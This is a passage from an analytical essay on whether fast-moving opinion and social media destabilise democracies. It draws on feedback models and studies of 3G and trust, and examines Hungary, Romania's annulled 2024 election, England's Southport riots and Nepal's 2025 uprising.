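The model fits a platform's moderators or a police force better than an elected government. The institution in the model tries to suppress what people want to do, whereas a democratic government is supposed to give voters more of what they want. In both cases the response eventually reduces the pressure that caused it, so the equations behave alike. But the steps in the simulation do not correspond to days or years, so its critical delays cannot be applied to parliaments. Itkin calls the equation "a caricature, not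 a forecast", and cites a 2012 study by Iijima in which delay did not affect stability for one class of models.

The result about memory may be more useful. Voters who judge a government by the latest news resemble the agents that reacted only to the latest signal. Voters who remember its whole record, or who rarely leave their party, should make the loop steadier. American party loyalties are about as stable as they were in the 1950s, while British voters now switch parties readily. If the comparison holds, the same electoral calendar could be safer in the United States than in Britain, but nobody has tested this.

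## What counts as destabilising a democracy

Gros's equations describe a democracy that swings back and forth for decades, but people who call a democracy unstable often mean instead that it recovers slowly from shocks, that its governments often fall, or that it is losing free elections, independent courts or civil liberties. A country can have any one of these four problems without the other three.

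### Countries with only one of the problems

In 1984, Ronald Reagan's government announced that it would stop funding foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortions. Democratic presidents dropped the rule in 1993, 2009 and 2021, and Republican presidents restored it in 2001, 2017 and 2025. A clinic that depends on American money can hardly plan beyond the next presidential election. But each reversal came from an elected president who had the power to make it. The reversals also don't require the feedback loop in Gros's argument. Each party has kept much the same position for forty years, and the policy changes when the presidency passes from one party to the other.

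Governments can also fall often while a democracy survives. Japan had six prime ministers between September 2006 and December 2012, none of whom lasted a year and a half, but its elections remained free. Italy had 67 governments in the 76 years to October 2022, about one every 14 months. The Christian Democrats were in nearly every government for almost half a century, so a new government often meant the same party with different ministers.

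In 1964, about 77% of Americans said they trusted their government to do the right thing always or most of the time. By 1974, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, the figure was about 36%, and it has never returned to its earlier level. After fifty years, it is hard to tell whether trust is recovering very slowly or has changed permanently.

Slow recovery is also different from being close to collapse. Wiesner, Birdi and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of democracies*, distinguish "engineering stability", which concerns how a system responds to small pushes, from "ecological stability", which concerns how large a push it can take and still return to where it was. A simple equation illustrates the difference:

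x′(t) = −k·x(t)·(1 − x(t)/b).

Here x is the damage from a shock, k sets how fast the country recovers, and b is the level of damage beyond which it cannot recover. Suppose one country has a k of 1 per year and a b of 0.1. Damage of 0.05 shrinks to 37% of its original size in about 18 months, but damage of 0.2 keeps growing. Another country has a k of 0.1 per year and a b of 1. Damage of 0.2 takes more than 11 years to shrink to 37% of its original size there, but the country does recover. The slower country would look worse after most shocks but would be safer in a severe crisis.

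### Hungary after 2010

Hungary lost much of its democracy under a stable government. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and a small ally won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without anyone else's support. They adopted a new one, which took effect in January 2012. They also filled a new media council with their own nominees and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the retirement law in November 2012, but by then other judges had taken many of the posts.

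The government also rewrote the electoral law. In 2014, Fidesz and its ally kept two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote, and they won again in 2018 and 2022. In September 2022, the European Parliament called Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy".

A country's democracy can decline even when its governments rarely fall, as Hungary's did between 2006 and 2017. Its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10, fell over the whole period (Wiesner and colleagues). The decline began before Orbán returned to power in 2010, so his laws cannot explain all of it.

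Democratic erosion in Hungary took years, but the lawmaking was often quick. Nobody in parliament could hold up a constitutional change that the governing parties wanted, so delay was not the main problem. Gros's model would also be a poor guide, because it applies only while institutions follow voters, and the government was changing the rules by which voters could remove it.

### Norms and what people think others believe

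The account by Wiesner and colleagues fits Hungary better because it does not depend on delay. Gros's loop is negative feedback, in which a change causes a response that reduces it. Wiesner and colleagues worry more about positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction and need not reverse. For example, rich people may use their influence to get laws that make them richer, which gives them still more influence. Similarly, if supporters forgive a politician for breaking a rule because they fear the other party more, the politician may break another.

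Much of democracy also depends on norms, shared expectations about how people should behave. Suppose a minister tells election officials to strike opposition supporters off the electoral roll. An official can refuse without much risk if she expects her colleagues to refuse too, but if she expects them to comply, she may lose her job by refusing and achieve nothing. Wiesner and colleagues describe work by one of them, the economist Don Ross, on a model in which officials' ability to resist authoritarian politicians depends on this confidence in each other. If that confidence collapsed, officials could become unwilling to uphold the law against tampering with the roll, even if the law itself stayed the same.

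False beliefs about what others think can therefore do damage even if nobody's values change. Wiesner and colleagues cite an Australian study from 2013 in which only 5–7% of the people surveyed denied that climate change was happening, but those people thought that 43–49% of the population agreed with them. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. People who think their opinion is widely shared are less likely to compromise and harder to persuade.

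Wiesner and colleagues argue that social media makes false consensus easier, because even the strangest opinion will have some supporters among more than a billion Facebook users. This is plausible, but the Australian figures do not establish it, because they concern beliefs about the climate and do not separate the effect of social media from other causes. If false consensus makes people harder to persuade, it also slows opinion down, which conflicts with the idea that opinion is speeding up.

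A stubborn minority can have a large influence in some models of opinion. In one that Wiesner and colleagues describe, by the physicist Serge Galam, people repeatedly meet in small groups and adopt the view of the group's majority. With random groups of three, an opinion that starts with 40% support falls to about 10% after four rounds. Now suppose that some of its supporters never change their minds, while everyone else does. The opinion's share then changes from p to

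3p² − 2p³ + a(1 − p)²

in each round, where a is the share of the population who are stubborn supporters. If a is above 3 − 2√2, or about 17%, they eventually convert everyone. Wiesner and colleagues report that stubborn people and contrarians can lower the support an opinion needs from 50% to as little as 10%. They acknowledge that such models are highly idealised. Real people don't automatically join the majority, and the other side usually has stubborn supporters too.

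Wiesner and colleagues also give a reason to want a difference in speed. In economics, they point out, a market's resting state tends to be stable only if the larger system around the market changes more slowly than it does. By the same reasoning, parties can compete under a constitution only if it changes more slowly than they do. In Hungary, the winners of one election rewrote the rules before the next. But rules can also be too rigid. Wiesner and colleagues mention the Anasazi, a people of the American Southwest, whose society may have collapsed because its rules and traditions kept it from adapting to a changed environment.

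### Mobile internet and trust in government

Some of the best cross-country evidence about the internet and politics comes from *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021). The paper studies the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse the web freely and watch videos. It combines coverage maps with Gallup's interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

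Guriev and colleagues compared regions that gained 3G coverage at different times. If confidence in the government fell from 50% to 44% in a region that got 3G, and from 50% to 48% in one that did not, they would attribute four points of the fall to 3G. Such a comparison can go wrong if phone companies expand first into places that are already turning against the government, but the researchers found no sign that approval was falling before 3G arrived. A second check, using lightning, confirmed the results. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the building of networks, but are unlikely to affect people's views of politicians in other ways.

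In an average region, 39% of the population gained 3G access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower confidence by 2.5/0.39, or about 6.4 points. 3G lowered confidence only where governments did not censor the internet, and did so more where they controlled the traditional media. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval.

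Guriev and colleagues also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. 3G coverage in the average region rose from 37% to 90% of the population, which reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populist governing parties also lost votes.

Of the four kinds of instability, these results bear most on how often governments fall. A party that loses nearly five points for being in power is more likely to lose office, although Guriev and colleagues measured votes, not how many governments fell. They also did not test whether opinion swung or whether countries recovered more slowly from shocks. Lower trust does not always harm democracy, because people in regions with 3G became more aware of real corruption, and democracy is meant to let voters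 remove corrupt governments.

The study measures the effect of access to mobile internet. 3G gave people more sources, videos and a way to reach large audiences, as well as faster news, so the study does not isolate the effect of speed. Guriev and colleagues also compared 3G with 2G, the older networks that offered calls, texts and very limited internet. People could pass on a rumour in seconds by text message, yet the spread of 2G did not lower approval of governments and, if anything, went with slightly higher approval. Fast messages between individuals therefore do not seem to be enough to turn the public against governments. But an earlier study by Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that 2G helped people in Africa organise protests during economic downturns, so a fast technology may help a determined minority act without changing most people's opinions.

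### Established democracies and other regimes

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) collected 496 articles on digital media and democracy published up to September 2021. Most linked internet or social-media use to greater political participation, and many linked it to greater knowledge. Most also linked it to lower trust in institutions, more polarization and more support for populists. Only 24 articles used methods that could identify causes, but their results were mostly similar.

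The reviewers found most of the beneficial effects in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and most of the harmful ones in Europe and the United States. One possible reason is that people with few independent sources of news gain more from the internet. Another is that researchers in different countries study different things. If Americans mostly study polarization and Brazilians mostly study participation, the United States will appear to suffer more harm even if the internet has the same effects in both countries. The reviewers also note a lack of research in authoritarian countries. A loss of trust means something different there, because distrust of a dictator may be a step towards democracy.

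The review counts beneficial and harmful findings but does not combine their sizes, so ten small effects count for more than one large one. The evidence also varies in quality. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, about 76% of the beneficial or harmful findings from studies without open data were beneficial, compared with 58% from studies with open data. The reviewers deliberately did not focus on institutions. The outcomes they examined might contribute to any of the four kinds of instability, but the reviewers did not measure whether elections became less free or policies began to swing. In every study in the main counts, the supposed cause was some kind of internet use, not how fast opinion moved.

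More recent work has not established that polarisation leads to the loss of democracy. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) notes that only one study has demonstrated a robust link between the two, using about a hundred country-years of data, the equivalent of 20 countries observed for five years each. Even a strong correlation would not show which came first, since a government that attacks the courts can also polarise the country.

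*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) comes closer to measuring the loss of democratic institutions, because it compares politicians' incivility with ratings of liberal democracy. In countries with ratings one standard deviation higher, incivility was about 0.65 percentage points lower. Within the same country, it was only about 0.12 percentage points lower when the rating was one standard deviation above its usual level. The larger difference between countries could come from long-standing differences in political culture. These comparisons do not test whether fast-moving opinion made politicians less civil or weakened institutions.

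Gallup and the Kettering Foundation surveyed 20,338 American adults in the summer of 2025. *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the heaviest social-media users were less enthusiastic about democracy, but that people who spent more time on social media were more likely to believe ordinary citizens could influence the country. The survey measured attitudes and time online, so it provides little evidence about how fast opinion moves or how well institutions were working. It also cannot show whether social media made people dissatisfied or dissatisfied people spent more time on it.

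### What people believe about social media

The public increasingly thinks that social media harms democracy. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, covered 37 countries in a report published in October 2026. Most people said that social media leads to manipulation and division, but also that it informs people and gives them a voice in politics (Fagan, 2026, *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy*). In the United States, 64% of adults said that it was harming their democracy (Fagan, 2026, *Americans Are Negative About Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*).

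Opinion was more favourable in 2022, when a median of 57% across 19 advanced economies considered social media good for their democracy and 35% considered it bad, according to PBS's *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations* (2022). AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026) reports that the share who consider it bad has since risen in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier figures. People in richer countries, such as Canada and Britain, were more negative than people in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria.

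That pattern resembles the one in the review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, but only weakly confirms it. Citizens of rich democracies may have noticed real harm, or they may have heard more politicians and journalists blame social media for results they dislike. A respondent who says social media is bad for democracy could be thinking of rude arguments, a lost election or a corrupted court. The answers are good evidence of what people believe but cannot show which kind of instability, if any, social media causes.

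### Access instead of speed

In Public Seminar's *Is social media destroying democracy* (2025), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media changed politics mainly by letting almost anyone publish. Speed plays no part in his explanation. Before the internet, he writes, a small, educated elite controlled newspapers and broadcasting. This elite was more liberal than the public on issues such as immigration and crime, and it often left out views that many people held. Once those people could publish for themselves, everyone else discovered how popular their views were, and populist parties that shared them benefited.

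Williams supports the first part with research by Laurenz Guenther, who found that on cultural issues in Europe, the average voter differs from the average member of parliament as much as the average conservative member differs from the average socialist one. Williams also cites research suggesting that conspiracy theories are no more widespread now than in the past, which would be surprising if algorithms were persuading many people to believe them. He accepts that ranking by engagement makes popular content worse, but thinks critics exaggerate how much this matters because blaming software is more comfortable than blaming voters.

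If Williams is right, a platform that delayed every post by a week would have much the same political effect, as long as anyone could still publish on it. His explanation also predicts a different kind of change from Gros's model. When a country gains access to social media, support for populists should rise and then level off as the new audience becomes part of normal politics, and there is no particular reason for it to swing back. In Williams's view, the danger is that popular movements with authoritarian leaders will win elections and weaken democratic institutions.

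The European results from Guriev and colleagues partly support him, since populists gained from 3G and other opposition parties did not. But left-wing populists gained too, which is hard to explain as a conservative public escaping liberal editors. Guriev and colleagues also found that 3G made people more aware of corruption, which suggests another reason for governments to lose votes that has little to do with culture. They did not test why populists in particular benefited.

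Access and speed are also difficult to separate because social media increased both at once. A newspaper editor could reject an angry letter, and even an accepted one might take several days to appear, whereas a social media post needs no editor's approval and appears immediately. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare places where the same number of people could publish but posts spread at different speeds. Cross-country studies of internet coverage do not provide that comparison.

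Some writers who agree that the old gatekeepers have lost power think Williams's emphasis on popular views leaves something out. *How many followers would Plato have*, an essay on the Journal of Democracy's website, accepts that publishers and editors were often insular, but argues that they also sorted ideas, however imperfectly. Without that sorting, readers may find many more opinions but have more trouble finding the informed ones. In a passage reproduced on downes.ca, the political scientist Henry Farrell, another of Wiesner's co-authors, argues that democracy is a collective enterprise, so people who concentrate on what social media does to individuals' knowledge mistake symptoms for causes.

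Farrell's point leads back to what people think others believe, which is where Williams disagrees most clearly with Wiesner and colleagues. Williams thinks social media has corrected a false impression by revealing views that were already popular, while Wiesner and colleagues think it can create one by making rare views look common. Both may be right, depending on the subject. A European who wants less immigration may learn online that many others do too, while someone who denies climate change may find an active group online and wrongly conclude that half the country agrees. Researchers could test this by asking people how many others share their views, comparing the answers with opinion polls, and checking whether people guess better or worse after they stop using social media.

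## Three fast crises: Romania, England and Nepal

In July 2024, a false name for a killer spread online within hours of the attack, and riots followed across England. That December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election between its two rounds because of a campaign on TikTok. In September 2025, Nepal's prime minister resigned five days after his government blocked most social media platforms. Speed alone would not make these crises examples of the instability that Gros describes. A government would also have to respond late to what the public wanted, and its response would have to push opinion back the other way.

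### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist with no party behind him, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The European Court of Human Rights decision *Călin Georgescu v. Romania* (Election Judgments) gives the dates of the court rulings. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) covers the polls and the dealings with TikTok.

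| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October–5 November 2024 | Polls put Georgescu below 1% |
| 20 November | The electoral bureau orders the removal of his unlabelled campaign posts |
| 22 November | TikTok says it has blocked the posts in Romania |
| 24 November | Georgescu comes first with 22.94% |
| 2 December | The Constitutional Court validates the result after a recount |
| 4 December | The president declassifies intelligence notes about the campaign |
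| 6 December | The court annuls the election, two days before the run-off |
| 17 December | The European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok |
| 9 March 2025 | The electoral bureau bars Georgescu from the rerun |
| 18 May 2025 | Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, wins the rerun |

Support for Georgescu grew fast, though perhaps not as fast as the polls suggest. They put him at 6.2% in mid-November and 10.6% three or four days before the vote, in which he got more than twice that. Since the late polls missed more than half of his support, the earlier ones may have missed some too.

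His voters may not have changed their views much either. A week after the first round, three nationalist parties won about 32% of the vote in parliamentary elections. Romania had one of the highest inflation rates in the European Union, and the two parties that had dominated its politics for decades were governing together, so voters tired of both had to look elsewhere. In October, the Constitutional Court had barred another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, from standing, which left her supporters without a candidate.

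The campaign behind the surge had begun months earlier. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) traces it to a channel on the messaging app Telegram that opened in June 2024. The channel had more than 1,800 pictures and videos for supporters to post elsewhere, with instructions to edit each one so that TikTok would treat it as original. Supporters also wrote Georgescu's name under other candidates' videos.

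His own TikTok account posted 29% fewer videos in November than in October, yet it got about 16 times as many likes and 12 times as many shares. The campaign's 12 most popular hashtags got 1.4 billion views, or about 74 for every Romanian. That figure exaggerates his audience at home, because it includes viewers abroad and may count videos with several of the hashtags more than once. Some of the views may also date from after the vote, when people were looking up the surprise winner.

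TikTok's ranking probably helped Georgescu in two ways. Coordinated likes and comments made his videos look popular, so the algorithm showed them to more people, who added likes of their own. The Romanian news site Recorder later reported that a businessman had tested this weakness by using fake engagement to get a video of an invented politician a million views in an hour. The intelligence service also complained that TikTok had classed Georgescu's posts as entertainment and shown them without restriction, while heavily filtering his rivals' posts. If that is right, the other candidates lost viewers because they had labelled their posts as the law required.

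Neither point shows how many Romanians would have seen Georgescu in a chronological feed. According to *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*, a question to the Commission by Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu (2025), a test by the campaign group Global Witness before the 2025 rerun found that TikTok favoured far-right content even for users with balanced interests. This suggests that the feed was biased in spring 2025, but it cannot measure the feed's effect on the vote the previous November.

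### How strong the evidence of manipulation is

The evidence is strongest for hidden funding. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. TikTok confirmed to the Romanian authorities that in the month before the vote one user, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 to accounts that promoted Georgescu. According to the intelligence note, some influencers deliberately left their paid posts unmarked.

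The evidence for a large network of fake accounts is more mixed. The intelligence note describes 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the election. But TikTok told the authorities it had found no evidence of such a network, according to a US congressional report quoted in bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*. According to TikTok figures in the same note, 1,183 accounts put a particular campaign hashtag on all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and the rest belonged to real people who supported him voluntarily.

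Prosecutors have since described a separate network, according to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet. They claim that more than 20,000 accounts created in 2022 and 2023 wrote over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu. According to leaked documents from the case, the computers controlling the accounts were in Turkey. If the claim is right, the operation was substantial, but the number of comments is a poor guide to how many votes they won.

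The public evidence that Russia directed the campaign is weaker still. DFRLab had found no ties to Russian groups by December 2024, and Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the declassified documents do not even suggest foreign funding. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general said Russia had waged a large-scale "hybrid war" on the election with bots and trolls, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). Dumitrescu's *US House of Representatives* reports that President Dan also considers Russian interference well documented and says it went beyond a single platform. Georgescu denies any link to Moscow.

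Georgescu's criminal trial, which opened on 9 September 2026, may not settle the question because it concerns what happened after the annulment. Prosecutors allege that he and Horațiu Potra discussed using people with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026).

One influencer campaign may have helped Georgescu by accident. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes how influencers praised an ideal president without naming anybody. Viewers then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. The declassified note had listed the influencer campaign's hashtag as part of his promotion, but the investigative site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, which was in government during the election campaign, had paid the influencers.

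### Whether the campaign or the annulment did more harm

The court annulled the election because of how the candidates had competed for votes. Nobody showed that officials had miscounted them. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, summarises the court's reasons: one candidate had misused the platforms' algorithms, left his advertisements unlabelled and reported a budget of zero, so voters had not been properly informed and his rivals had not had an equal chance.

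Georgescu would have missed the run-off if one in six of his voters had stayed at home. He finished 3.8 percentage points, or about 350,000 votes, ahead of the third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu. He had been below 1% in the polls a few weeks earlier, so his TikTok campaign could easily have won him that many votes. But much of that campaign was legal, and nobody can say how many votes came from the hidden payments and fake accounts alone.

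Critics of the annulment object to how the court reached it. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) calls the ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history and notes that four days earlier the same court had declined to annul the vote. By the time it changed its mind, Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, did not examine the facts of the case but recommended that courts not annul elections solely on classified information, according to Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025).

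Romania's governing parties supported the annulment, while Georgescu and his allies called it a judicial coup, according to PISM (2024), a Polish research institute. His supporters had some reason to feel cheated, especially after the authorities barred Georgescu, the front-runner, from standing again.

The nationalist vote rose after the annulment. In the first round of the rerun in May 2025, the nationalist George Simion won about 41%, more than the 37% he and Georgescu had won between them in November. He then lost the runoff to Dan by 46% to 54%, on a turnout of about 65%. Anger at the annulment may have helped Simion, but he also benefited from having no serious nationalist rival.

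The harm from the annulment is more certain, since it cancelled more than nine million votes, while the number of votes won illegally is unknown. Annulment may still have been less harmful than letting the result stand, which would have rewarded a candidate who had apparently broken campaign finance rules, and Romania did hold another competitive election within six months. But a court that cancels an election should be able to show the public its evidence, and Romania's court relied on a few intelligence notes that had been made public two days earlier.

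### Two years of proceedings against TikTok

The European Commission acted quickly at first. On 5 December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve election data, and 12 days later it opened a case, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. The case covers political advertising and the risk that people could manipulate TikTok's recommendations, as SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) explains.

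The case then slowed down. In January 2026, two Romanian members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission was still collecting data about elections that were long over. One of them, Vlad Voiculescu, said democracy could not be defended "with the speed of administrative correspondence", according to Agerpres' *European Commission confirms investigation into Romania's elections and TikTok's interference* (2026). On 8 October 2026, almost 22 months after opening the case, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

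In November 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed in a different case. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns users' mental health and does not mention elections. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the finding as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

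TikTok changed its practices before the investigation reached a verdict. Euronews (2025) reported that by April 2025 the company had improved its labelling of political accounts and added 120 experts to its team for the Romanian election. An open investigation can evidently influence a company long before it leads to a fine, although these changes came too late for the first vote.

### England after the Southport attack

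On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town near Liverpool. The main official account of what happened online is *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2024, 11:47 | Police receive the first reports of the attack |
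| 29 July, 16:49 | A post on X gives a false name for the attacker and calls him an asylum seeker |
| 30 July | Police say the name is wrong, and that evening rioters attack a mosque in Southport |
| 1 August | A judge allows the media to name the attacker, who comes from Cardiff |
| 3–4 August | The violence peaks, and crowds attack hotels that house asylum seekers |
| 7 August | A court jails three men for violence in Southport and Liverpool |
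| 9 August | Courts jail two men for encouraging violence online |
| 11 July 2025 | The committee publishes its report |

The false name, Ali Al-Shakati, appeared about five hours after the attack. The committee reports that people saw the name 420,000 times, but that its "potential reach" was 1.7 billion. Potential reach adds up the followers of every account or page that used the name, including followers who never saw the post, so it is a poor measure of the actual audience. False claims about the attacker in general had 155 million impressions on X by 9 August. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person could account for dozens.

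Ranking and recommendation tools certainly displayed the name. X listed it as a trending topic in Britain, and TikTok suggested it to users as something others had searched for. TikTok says it removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day. Few of the most popular posts carried corrections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts that had shared harmful or misleading material about the unrest. Only 0.1%, or about one post, had a Community Note, a correction added by X users.

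The committee concluded that recommendation algorithms had played "a key part" in driving the violence. Its evidence came mostly from written submissions and witnesses, and it had no comparison with a platform or town where the algorithms were switched off. The report calls for more research into how far recommendation algorithms spread harm. It is reasonable to conclude that they gave the false claims a bigger audience, but not to estimate how many riots they caused.

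The false name cannot fully explain the riots, because the worst violence came two or three days after the media had published the real one. Some rioters continued even after learning that the attacker was British. England's police inspectorate later pointed to deprivation, anger about migration policy and declining trust in the police, and found no conclusive evidence that any one group had planned the disorder. One of the committee's witnesses, from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, compared X to a carrier pigeon and asked whether people would once have blamed the pigeon, but X's algorithm also selects which messages reach strangers.

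### Fast courts and slow law

The police could say that the rumoured name was false, but they could not answer the rumour fully because English law protects the identity of children accused of crimes and restricts what the authorities can publish before a trial. The police and prosecutors discussed releasing information about the attacker's religion and decided against it. Another parliamentary committee concluded that this lack of information had allowed misinformation to grow.

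The criminal courts, however, moved fast. The first prison sentences for the Southport riot came eight days after it. On 7 August, one man posted on X encouraging an attack on an immigration lawyer's office, and on 9 August a judge jailed him for more than three years. By the end of the month, police had made nearly 1,300 arrests and charged about 800 people.

The riots had mostly stopped by then. On the evening of 7 August, when many towns expected more violence, thousands of people turned out to oppose the rioters, but hardly any came. The arrests and sentences probably helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the counter-protests and the large number of police on the streets.

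Legislation was slower. The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful content online, became law in October 2023, six years after the government's first consultation paper, and many of its duties were not in force when the riots began. The minister responsible told the committee that the Act would have made a real difference had it been fully in force, because the regulator, Ofcom, could have insisted that platforms remove illegal posts. The committee disagreed, because most false claims about the attacker were legal and the Act was not designed to deal with them.

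If the committee is right, passing the Act three years sooner would have done little to prevent the riots, because politicians had known about misinformation and had chosen to leave most of it out of the law. The government replied to the committee in October 2025, and they still disagreed about that choice in May 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

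The damage was serious but short-lived by the standards of political instability. Rioters injured more than a hundred police officers, burned cars and a library, and terrified Muslims and migrants in more than two dozen towns and cities. The government, which had taken office less than four weeks before the attack, stayed in power, and the courts and elections continued as normal. Public attention shifted to immigration, which in August topped Ipsos's monthly survey of the most important issues for the first time since 2016. But the riots did not cause a sudden reversal of immigration policy.

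### Nepal's five days

Nepal's crisis was faster and far deadlier. On 4 September 2025, K. P. Sharma Oli's government ordered internet companies to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had not registered with the authorities. Hogan Lovells' *Nepal* gives the main constitutional dates from 12 September.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | The government blocks 26 platforms |
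| 8 September | Police fire on protesters and 19 people die; the government lifts the ban that night |
| 9 September | Crowds burn the parliament building, and Oli resigns |
| 10 September | Members of an online forum choose Sushila Karki as their candidate for interim leader |
| 12 September | Karki becomes interim prime minister, and the president dissolves parliament |
| 5 March 2026 | Nepal holds a general election |
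| 27 March 2026 | Balendra Shah becomes prime minister |

The ban determined when the protests began, but people had been angry for much longer. In the weeks before the ban, young Nepalis had been sharing videos of politicians' children with designer handbags and expensive holidays. About a fifth of young people were out of work, and remittances from Nepalis working abroad amounted to about a third of the country's economy. Three elderly party leaders had spent years taking turns as prime minister, and the country had had more than a dozen governments since it abolished the monarchy in 2008.

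Ranking may have helped the videos reach an audience, especially on TikTok, which had registered with the government and so stayed available during the ban. No study has measured how much it helped. The protests grew while the other platforms were blocked, but this is weak evidence that protesters did not need them, because many people evaded the ban with software that hid their location, and the ban gave people a new reason to protest.

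The police killings changed the crisis more than anything posted online. On the morning of 8 September, the protesters wanted an end to corruption and to the ban. The government lifted the ban that night, four days after imposing it, but 19 people were already dead and lifting it no longer satisfied the protesters. The next day, crowds attacked government buildings and politicians' homes, and Oli resigned. At least 77 people died in the unrest in all, according to DW's *Nepal* (2026).

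Granovetter's thresholds are one possible explanation for the escalation. The killings may have angered people enough to join when they would otherwise have waited for a larger crowd, even though joining had become more dangerous. Online videos of the shooting could have spread that anger within minutes. But shooting demonstrators provoked revolutions long before social media existed, and the government might well have survived the week if it had held its fire.

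### An interim leader from a chat forum

The protesters had no official leaders, so many met on Discord, a chat platform best known among video gamers. More than 100,000 people joined one group, where members debated who should run the country. About 7,700 voted in a poll there, and roughly half chose Karki, a retired chief justice with a reputation for fighting corruption.

Nepal's president appointed Karki after two days of talks with the army chief and representatives of the protesters, so reports that the country elected its leader on Discord are exaggerated. The voters in the Discord poll were a tiny share of a country of about 30 million, and nobody checked whether they were Nepali. The Discord forum helped a leaderless movement agree on a name quickly, which made it easier for the president and the army to negotiate with it.

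Her appointment strained the constitution, which provides for a prime minister from the lower house. But it led to an ordinary election within six months, more than a year and a half early. The four-year-old Rastriya Swatantra Party won 182 of the 275 seats, two short of two-thirds. The Nepali Congress won 38 and Oli's party 25. Shah, a 35-year-old rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu, stood in Oli's constituency and beat him by 68,348 votes to 18,734, according to Asia News Network's *Rapper-turned-politician Balen Shah on course to become Nepal’s new prime minister*.

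The result suggests that the anger behind the protests was lasting, because a passing mood would have faded in six months. Channels TV (2026) attributes Shah's rise to hostility to the establishment and young people's anger about corruption. His large majority gave him the power to pass reforms quickly, but he also inherited a struggling economy (Connor, 2026), and creating jobs takes much longer than passing laws.

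### Where institutions were fast and where they were slow

Emergency institutions acted quickly in all three countries. Romania's court took 12 days to annul the vote, English judges took about a week to jail rioters, and Nepal's president replaced a prime minister in three days. Platform regulation was slow in Romania and England, which had laws meant for such problems but could not use them in time. In Nepal, the political system was slow to respond to corruption, which people had complained about for years.

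Some of the worst damage came from fast decisions. Romania's court reversed itself in four days on evidence that the public had barely seen. Nepal's government imposed a sweeping ban, and its police shot protesters on the first day of mass demonstrations. Longer deliberation could have prevented some of this harm, so the Romanian and Nepali cases weaken the argument that governments should simply act faster. English courts also moved quickly, but they applied familiar criminal laws to people who mostly pleaded guilty.

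Ranked feeds probably enlarged the audience in Romania and England, and may have done so in Nepal. Much of the organising took place on services that mostly show messages in the order they arrive. Georgescu's supporters got their instructions on Telegram, English rioters used Telegram and WhatsApp, and Nepali protesters debated on Discord. A switch to chronological feeds would therefore not have changed the organisers' main tools, though it might have reduced the number of people they could organise.

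None of the cases shows the delayed loop. In Romania, an institution responded to the election result within days, and the nationalist vote was slightly larger afterwards. This looks more like the positive feedback that worries Wiesner and colleagues, in which distrust leads to a drastic measure that creates more distrust, although Dan's victory interrupted the sequence.

England resembles Itkin's model of punishment more than Gros's model of elections. When the number of rioters rose, the authorities cracked down within days. The streets were quiet again within about ten days, as the model predicts when the delay is short. But a single outbreak is weak evidence for the model, particularly as riots usually die down on their own.

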